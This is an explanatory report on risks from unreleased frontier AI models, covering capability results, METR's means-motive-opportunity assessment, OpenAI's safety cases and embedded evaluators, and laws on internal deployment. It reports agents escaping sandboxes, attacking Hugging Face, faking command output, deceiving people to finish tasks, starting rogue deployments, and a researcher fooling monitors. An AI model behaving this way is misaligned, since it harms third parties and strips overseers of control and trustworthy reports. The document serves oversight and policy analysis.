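Progress inside a company can also surprise the company. On August 10, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. Alpöge had a full proof 97 days after the announcement, though he may have used different techniques or a newer model.

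### What more computing time could draw from a released model

An unreleased model's success may also be evidence of what similar models already on sale can do. If better tools, more computing time or an expert's guidance contributed to the success, a customer who can pay for them might get a similar result from a somewhat weaker model.

This is most likely where a computer can cheaply check an answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a released model has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Someone who tries once will almost certainly fail and may conclude that the model can't do it. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts, and has a checker to pick out a correct answer, will probably succeed:

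> 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Mathematics is suited to this approach because Lean can reject wrong proofs. Hacking is too, because an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. In biology, each check may take weeks in a laboratory, so extra attempts help less. Extra attempts also don't help if the model is missing an idea the problem requires, since its chance of success on each attempt may be close to zero.

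Anthropic could settle how much this matters for the Riemann proof by giving Fable 5.2 the same tools, computing budget and human help on a similarly hard problem and comparing the results. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and until someone does, the proof is weak evidence about Fable. Alpöge's months of work are at least a reason not to judge a released model's limits from a few short conversations.

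### Accidents, theft and misuse by insiders

A model can harm people who have never used it. The best-documented cases are accidents. During OpenAI's July test, agents broke into Hugging Face, which was not taking part. Anthropic and Meta have also reported escapes from isolated test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The article adds that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Mythos 5, which vetted customers could already use, so testing can be dangerous after release too.

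A stolen model would be available to people its developer never approved, without the classifiers that protect a released product. If it was still in training when stolen, it might not have learned to refuse harmful requests either.

An employee could misuse a model without stealing it. Far fewer people can use an internal model than a product, but some of them can use versions without the normal refusals or run many copies at once. OpenAI limited who could use Astra's checkpoints partly to protect against such misuse. There seems to be much less public evidence about theft and insider misuse of frontier models than about accidents, and companies have little reason to publicize theft or misuse.

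### The lattice results

A discovery can spread more widely than the model that made it. Anthropic's results from November 30 concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem very hard even for quantum computers, so cryptographers have used them to build new encryption to replace older systems that a large quantum computer could break. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency.

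Claude found a faster quantum attack on this kind of lattice. If n is the size of each structured part and the number of parts is fixed, the cost of the attack grows roughly as follows, where c is a constant:

> n^(c · log₂ n) = 2^(c · (log₂ n)²)

If an attack's running time is exponential in n, doubling n doubles the exponent. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent for Claude's attack by only about 27%, from 64c to 81c. Making each part bigger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

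The formula does not show that the attack is practical, because c can be large. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Since both use n = 256, c would have to be well above 16. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far beyond anyone's reach. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels by adding parts while keeping n fixed, so the faster growth in n does not apply directly.

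The cryptographers therefore concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. They expect others to improve it soon but don't know whether the improvements will reduce the resources a real attack would need. For now, they recommend continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and making systems easy to change. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, also remained confident in them.

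Some of the findings were good news for security. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and other results strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic code, found the attack itself somewhat reassuring. He argued in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the companies were evidently examining the new standards and that this was the best attack they had found.

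Anthropic gave the results to several of the reviewers on November 16, two weeks before publishing them. This let the public read the expert assessment on the same day as the attack. Without that assessment, a headline about AI breaking new encryption could have persuaded some organisations to keep their older, weaker systems.

### The weaknesses the companies have not published

People soon confused the lattice results with a more serious discovery. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers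 and do not affect the new standards.

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies have not named the affected systems and will not publish their methods. They plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended. Valsorda inferred from the official guidance that the problem probably lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic. An attacker can read the same guidance and use a released model to search for flaws in the same curves, so withholding the method may delay attacks only for a limited time.

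Secrecy harms everyone else as well. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) warns that organisations without solid information may rush the change and take important systems offline. This can happen even if nobody uses an unreleased model. For example, a hospital could lose access to its records because an engineer hurried to fix a weakness that nobody had explained properly.

### Whether the strongest models should stay internal

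The main argument for keeping the strongest models internal is that a company can supervise a few thousand employees more closely than hundreds of millions of customers. Anthropic doubts that its public safeguards can prevent every universal jailbreak. Mills describes a compromise in which frontier models stay inside the companies and outsiders use them through products for fields such as science and mathematics. This would give customers some of the benefits without letting them ask the model for anything they liked.

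Keeping a model internal doesn't reduce the risk of accidents during testing, and could increase it if staff rely heavily on the model and the company skips safety work it would have done before a release. This makes the reply from Anthropic's spokesperson hard to dismiss. The policy addresses misuse by the public, but Axios's sources were at least as worried about models that their own developers couldn't control.

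Outside scrutiny would also be weaker. Customers and independent researchers find faults that a company misses, as Amazon's researchers did within days of Fable 5's launch. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants AI companies to report which attacks they tried, which systems withstood them and how much effort they spent on each. A failed attack can be reassuring only if people know the attempt was serious. A company can publish these details without releasing the model, but it has less reason to when no customer is waiting for them.

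Keeping models internal would also concentrate power. A company with sole access to the best model could use it to speed up its own research, find flaws in competitors' software or decide which scientific problems get attention. Governments could gain power too. Soghoian cites a December 6 Reuters report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed a "first look" at findings from future work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the agency is also considering security clearances for sensitive research and limits on what commercial users can do.

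An agency that both protects its own country's secrets and breaks other countries' codes has mixed motives. If it hears about a weakness first, it could help everyone fix it or keep it secret to use for spying. Soghoian would rather have NIST speak for the government, with independent cryptographers briefed and free to talk. He also thinks stopping the companies' research would not work, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American companies aren't the only ones doing this research.

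If a company keeps its model internal and a rival can find the same security flaws within a few months, the company should spend those months helping people fix them, as Anthropic did for some organisations through Project Glasswing. Keeping a model internal is hardest to justify when the company also withholds what defenders need to protect themselves.

Some of Axios's sources would go further and stop training new models, which would also prevent accidents with them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, told Axios in August that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough. He wants governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems. That would also mean giving up some of the discoveries, including any weaknesses that defenders would want to know about first.

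## Outside reviews that do not wait for a release

If companies keep their strongest models internal, outside testers who arrive shortly before a launch will never see them. In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which was not tied to any launch. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR test their most capable internal models and see unpublished information, such as how staff used them. Later in the year, OpenAI set out how it should justify large training runs and agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company.

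### Why METR assessed companies

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a company much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives some reasons. A misaligned model could tamper with its successor long before anyone releases it. The danger also depends on company procedures that a test of the model alone can't measure, such as whether monitors cover every use and how staff respond to alerts. Apollo argues that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

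Some findings also go out of date faster than others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest, because new models and jailbreaks keep appearing. They cite an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who has the authority to stop a project last longest. An assessor can therefore retest models often and review a company's decision-making less often.

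Periodic reviews have weaknesses too, including delay. METR's report covered February and March but wasn't published until May 19. A week earlier, OpenAI's agents had already begun using the package service as a message board. Outsiders also have less leverage when a review isn't tied to a launch, because the company doesn't have to wait for the result before selling something.

### Means, motive and opportunity

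METR examined the risk that AI agents would intentionally cause harm from inside a company. It divided the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would succeed despite the safeguards). Serious harm of this kind requires all three, so strong evidence against any one would limit the risk even if the other two looked worrying.

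To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. It rated how far each agent had knowingly exceeded its task and what the agent had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations, which seems wise because models so often recognise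 tests. But the judgement then depends on incidents that somebody noticed, and the collection would miss an agent that hid its actions well.

The evidence on opportunity came partly from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have exposed the attempts almost immediately. The models METR studied needed to reason in writing on hard tasks, so a monitor could read their plans. METR therefore thought these models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

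METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which they keep working without anyone at the company knowing or having agreed to it. The agents seemed to have both the skills and a reason to start one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

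The July attack on Hugging Face was broadly consistent with METR's reassurance. Hundreds of agents worked together without permission, but they could not continue once people acted to stop them. However, that reassurance depended on an active investigation, and OpenAI was not conducting one during the attack.

The reassurance has probably weakened since, because it depended heavily on models having to write out their reasoning, and Astra needed to do this less than its predecessor. A repeat of the exercise would need to examine this change first.

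METR gave each company a private report, and each company could approve which of its unpublished evidence was made public. This probably made the companies more willing to share evidence with METR, but a company could also withhold evidence from the public that would have helped readers judge METR's conclusions. The four companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could refuse next time. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from an advocacy newsletter, called on Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory.

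### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer has to state each claim, connect it to evidence and address the ways it could be wrong, so good test results alone are not enough. For example, to argue that test agents could not reach the internet, OpenAI would have had to consider the package service that all the agents shared.

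OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, applied the idea to models still in training. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

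*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) explains that the documentation should cover three layers of protection. The first is the training itself, in which AI agents look for and fix tasks that reward cheating, and people review the data. The second is containment, which includes tamper-proof records of what agents do and regular attempts to break the sandboxes. The third is monitoring, with training pausing automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a set deadline.

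Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. This is a stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations under the Preparedness Framework. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

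Under the guidelines, researchers should run experiments to find the cause of a serious incident, such as removing one suspected factor at a time, and OpenAI should then publish the findings. This goes further than the company's August report on Hugging Face, published a month earlier, which contained no such experiment.

IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) also describes a requirement that OpenAI be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects. With such a record for the Hugging Face prototype, OpenAI could say which deployed products the prototype had influenced, and an outside reviewer could check the claim.

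### OpenAI's three stages

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards among research, internal use and external release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Main safeguards | What the evidence is meant to establish |
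|---|---|---|
| Research | Training without live internet access; isolated environments; monitoring of all activity by the most capable research models | The model is contained, and OpenAI can stop it if it starts to get out |
| Internal use | Tests of the model's behaviour and of the monitors before staff get access; monitoring of every use that involves tools | The model behaves as intended, and monitors would notice if it did not |
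| Release | Further safety tests; protections against misuse; outside testing; a review of alerts from internal use | The product is safe enough for large numbers of users, including some who will try to misuse it |

Safety cases for training would add a check during the research stage, when the Hugging Face prototype did its damage.

OpenAI tests containment by having teams of its models try to escape or reach the internet. If a research model gets online, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for them. OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, but that would not have helped on June 27, when responders let the run continue. The automatic pause is more valuable because it doesn't depend on someone making the right decision under pressure.

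OpenAI's sandboxes still fail sometimes. From September 20 to October 1, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes cannot be breached. METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company has since widened that monitoring.

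Staff can use a model with access to the internet and company systems before it has gone through release testing, so the earlier review has to be good enough to protect outsiders too. Internal use also produces evidence that tests can't, as OpenAI found with its long-running model in July. The company says it held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

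### Four organisations inside OpenAI

On September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations on November 16:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors.
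- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work, will help to monitor and debug training runs.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

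Apollo's work comes closest to an outside check on a safety case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim matters for the other three because a model that can hide its reasoning could also hide an attempt at subversion.

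### How independent the reviewers are

Access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, along with selected tests, many transcripts and the documentation for safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the people Transluce sends.

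Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may well deter employees with serious concerns from getting in touch. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

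METR seems to have the most freedom to follow the evidence. Within the training run it is assessing, it sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. That should help it avoid the problem it had in its inquiry into the July intrusion, when OpenAI selected the first transcripts it received.

Money is less of a concern for two of the organisations, Transluce and METR. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment. METR is funded by donations, publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and accepts free model use from the companies it studies. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's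 work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an independent audit.

Even unpaid reviewers depend on the company to invite them back. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies, including tests of OpenAI's training against scheming. Apollo therefore knows things a newcomer would not, but it may now have to judge methods it helped OpenAI study.

The limits on publication matter most for unreleased models, because Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that an internal model deceived its testers while the released ones did not, the public would read only about the released ones. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above management, will get the complete findings, but customers and other companies will not. METR's May report was more useful here because it included public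 conclusions about internal models.

OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Both organisations can disclose how these restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the requests for access that OpenAI declined. These disclosures give OpenAI a reason not to refuse too many requests, and readers should check them before relying on a reassuring result.

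The assessors have more time than most testers get before a launch. Apollo had three days with Astra and now has four months. Four months is slightly longer than the usual gap between major releases, which Gomez and colleagues put at 110 days, so OpenAI may have replaced some of the models by the time Apollo finishes. Apollo's findings on training incentives and monitoring should stay useful for longer. Transluce's six weeks start in early December, and a broader assessment is intended for early 2027, but the two sides have not agreed on how much access Transluce will have.

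## What the law requires before release and during internal use

METR, Apollo and the other assessors are working inside OpenAI because the company invited them, but a law can require a company to report on its models. California and the European Union had laws on frontier models in force by December 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three cover internal use to some extent, but their most detailed requirements apply only when a company releases a model.

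### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which develop such models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

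These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading human control.

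SB 53 sets no capability thresholds and doesn't specify which safeguards are good enough, so each company still writes its own rules in its framework. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. But a company that breaks its framework now risks a fine as well as damage to its reputation.

A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The developer can publish it on launch day and needs nobody's approval. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators.

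The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), which the site checked on November 10, still listed the January start date.

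New York State Senate's *S. 8828* differs from SB 53 in a few ways. Developers send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. The office can also write further rules. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York, even privately. This duty applies earlier than any other in either state law, but the statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, not its models.

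### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. A signatory that puts a model on the market must have a detailed Model Report on the model's abilities and test results. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that for a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a "high-level description" of the company's procedures.

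It is less clear when the Act covers a purely internal model. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal use, but the relevant article on the general-purpose models inside those systems mentions only placing them on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act helps resolve this. It states that a model should count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

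Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act probably covers most models doing real work inside a company in the EU. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service, and systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. They think a company shouldn't be able to use the science exemption for a system that speeds up commercial model development. The boundaries of these exemptions were still untested when they wrote in January.

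| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same threshold, for models at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Before or at release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Detailed Model Report for regulators |
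| Reports on internal use | Risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Risk summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | Mainly a high-level framework, to the EU's AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred | Report to regulators at any stage of a covered model's life |
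| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025; fines due to start in August 2026 |

Both states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

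A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California. California's fine might be too small to change a company's decision about a valuable model, but a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general might influence it.

### A prototype that causes harm during a test

Suppose a large developer in California builds a research prototype above the 10^26 threshold and never offers it to customers. During a hacking test, the prototype escapes its sandbox, breaks into another company's servers and copies private data. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $20 million.

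Before the test, California's SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report from the developer, because it hasn't made the prototype available to anyone else. Lending the prototype to an outside evaluator wouldn't trigger the requirement. The developer's published framework must still cover catastrophic risk from internal use and the security of unreleased weights. SB 53 doesn't itself require sandbox inspections, but if the developer commits in its framework to inspecting the sandbox before every hacking test and staff skip an inspection, the developer has broken the law even if nothing goes wrong.

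The framework must also describe a review to be done before the company uses a model "extensively" internally, but the law doesn't define "extensively." It's unclear whether a few researchers running thousands of copies would count.

The developer must report the break-in within 15 days if it is a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways. Two of the definitions require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which most naturally means harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during tests designed to bring it out, but a hacking test usually isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer.

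So the developer would probably not have to report the incident if the prototype only exploited a software flaw, but might have to if the prototype also faked its logs. The real incident in July was a borderline case because some agents faked the output of their commands, but the published accounts don't make clear whether this misled OpenAI's monitors.

The quarterly summary is a separate requirement. It covers the developer's risk assessments, not its incidents, so it might not include a break-in that the developer never assessed as a catastrophic risk.

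From January, the same prototype would also fall under New York's law if the developer built or ran any part of it there. New York defines critical safety incidents as California does, so the same doubt applies, but the developer would have 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days.

EU law is the least certain in how it treats unreleased models. Kwon and Casper read the Code's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches as covering models that a company never releases. But the Code applies only to models that the Act covers, and the Act may not cover a prototype used only for tests, perhaps entirely outside Europe.

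In the Hugging Face incident, a duty to report near misses could have made more difference than shorter reporting deadlines. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, the day after it found the stolen credentials. New York's rule would have given it until July 23 and California's until August 4, so shorter deadlines alone would not have brought the incident to light sooner. But OpenAI had confirmed on June 27 that test agents had taken over an internal service. If it had been required to report near misses within 72 hours, a regulator would have known by June 30, eleven days before the break-in. The regulator might have done nothing, but OpenAI would at least have had to explain the alert to an outsider.

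A federal draft from June 2026 moved partly in this direction by not requiring actual harm in its definition of a critical safety incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the definition leaves out models that deceive their developers, which is the part of the state definition that best fits this example.

Neither state law compensates the company whose servers the prototype attacked. The company would have to rely on existing law, which both acts leave in place.

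### What regulators still can't see

Kwon and Casper trace these difficulties to the rules for ordinary products, which assume that a company finishes developing a product before anyone relies on it and that the danger starts when the product reaches the market. But an AI model can do valuable work inside a company while researchers are still training it, so there may be no moment when development ends and use begins.

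This leaves the laws' scope unclear, as with California's undefined "extensive" use. California could clarify the term in practice, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had a bigger gap. It would have let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applied only to models that left the developer's custody. A developer could have ignored the demands and kept using its model internally.

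The laws also rely on assessments at fixed intervals, while an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then keeps fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools. By March the system's abilities may be quite different, but the company can decide that no single change was large enough to report. Quarterly summaries can also arrive too late. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published the model's system card, and a quarterly report could have missed that whole period.

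The third gap is that regulators depend on companies to tell them what exists. An internal model has no customers or independent researchers who might report its problems. Both state laws require summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither provides an independent way to check the summaries. California protects employees who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers, but the RAISE Act has no such protection. Regulators of other dangerous technologies see much more. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before they test a drug on people.

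Kwon and Casper's broadest argument is that internal use is "upstream" of the products people can buy. If a company uses its best model to design experiments and train the next one, its private decisions determine which products exist later and when. People who only use safe, released models therefore still have reason to care about the unreleased ones.

The argument is persuasive about the pace and direction of development, since Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by the company's estimate. It is less conclusive about faults, because there seems to be no public case of an internal model passing a hidden fault to a frontier product. This uncertainty is a reason for disclosure, because outsiders can't look for such a case without knowing which models helped build which products.

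### What companies could disclose

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer from Apollo Research, was an early attempt to set out the risks of internal deployment. It warned that models could exploit their privileged access to weights and training systems, and that a few insiders could gain too much power. It called for regular reporting and outside oversight, but there was still little guidance on what the reports should contain.

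*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of disclosures for any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it. Apollo's definition covered only systems available exclusively inside the company. The broader definition makes sense because a model on sale can have far more access and fewer safeguards when its developer uses it.

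The questions fall into four groups: the model's capabilities, how the company uses it, what safeguards apply, and who is in charge. For example, a company would report how long the model works without human direction, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested the model's ability to fool its monitors. It would also state whether the internal model belongs to the same family as a product, or is a fine-tuned or distilled version of one. Customers would have needed this information to judge what OpenAI's research prototype meant for the products they were using.

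Companies have reasonable objections to publishing this information. Disclosing how their models are related could reveal a new pre-training run to competitors well before release. Rivals might also move much of their computing power to internal research if they learned that another company had done so. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators or auditors first and publishing after a short delay, with figures that show the trend but not the exact amounts. This deals with most of the trade-secret problem, but a company could still be embarrassed if a regulator disliked what it learned.

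A detailed description of a company's monitors could help attackers, or a misaligned model that reads it, get around those monitors. Only people who need these details should have them. But a regulator that collected them from every leading company would be an attractive target for spies, and would need much better security than most government offices have.

Tests and reports also cost money. Some of the proposed benchmarks are hard to run reliably, so Charnock and colleagues suggest updating the scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The largest developers already run similar tests for their releases and could probably afford this. Regulators may struggle more, because they have to find people who can understand the results.

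The strongest objection to stricter rules is that requiring permission for every experiment on an internal model would slow safety research along with everything else. Studies of deception and sabotage often need models with weakened safeguards, which a cautious regulator would be slowest to approve. This is a good argument against requiring approval for small experiments, but a much weaker one against requiring the company to file a report afterwards or to pass a check before it starts thousands of agents with hacking skills.

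### How the US proposals would move the gate

On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the US Senate for mandatory, independent examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that were in Congress by early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

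Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. The gate would still apply at release, but the company would no longer make the final decision. According to Hashim and colleagues, the act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Requiring approval for release would not, on its own, have affected a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

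Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testing organisations, but it is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. After the Hugging Face incident, another House Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed to add rules on containing models to the July version (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules would address the cause of the incident more directly than any test of a finished product.

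The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would extend release gates furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let the center ban fully automated AI research.

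The draft might still not cover some prototypes, depending on whether a test by a handful of researchers counts as internal deployment. Its liability rule could matter more in such cases. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a victim like Hugging Face might have a claim whether or not the developer planned to sell the model. Developers would then have a financial reason to secure their tests, even those a regulator doesn't know about.

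Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately, but most other measures would start only 18 months after the draft became law. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. At that rate, companies would release about five more generations of models during those 18 months.

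A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the same government center track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking alone would not stop anything, but it would give regulators information they lack about what happens before release.

In his November essay, Dario Amodei proposed a gate at that earlier stage. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait.

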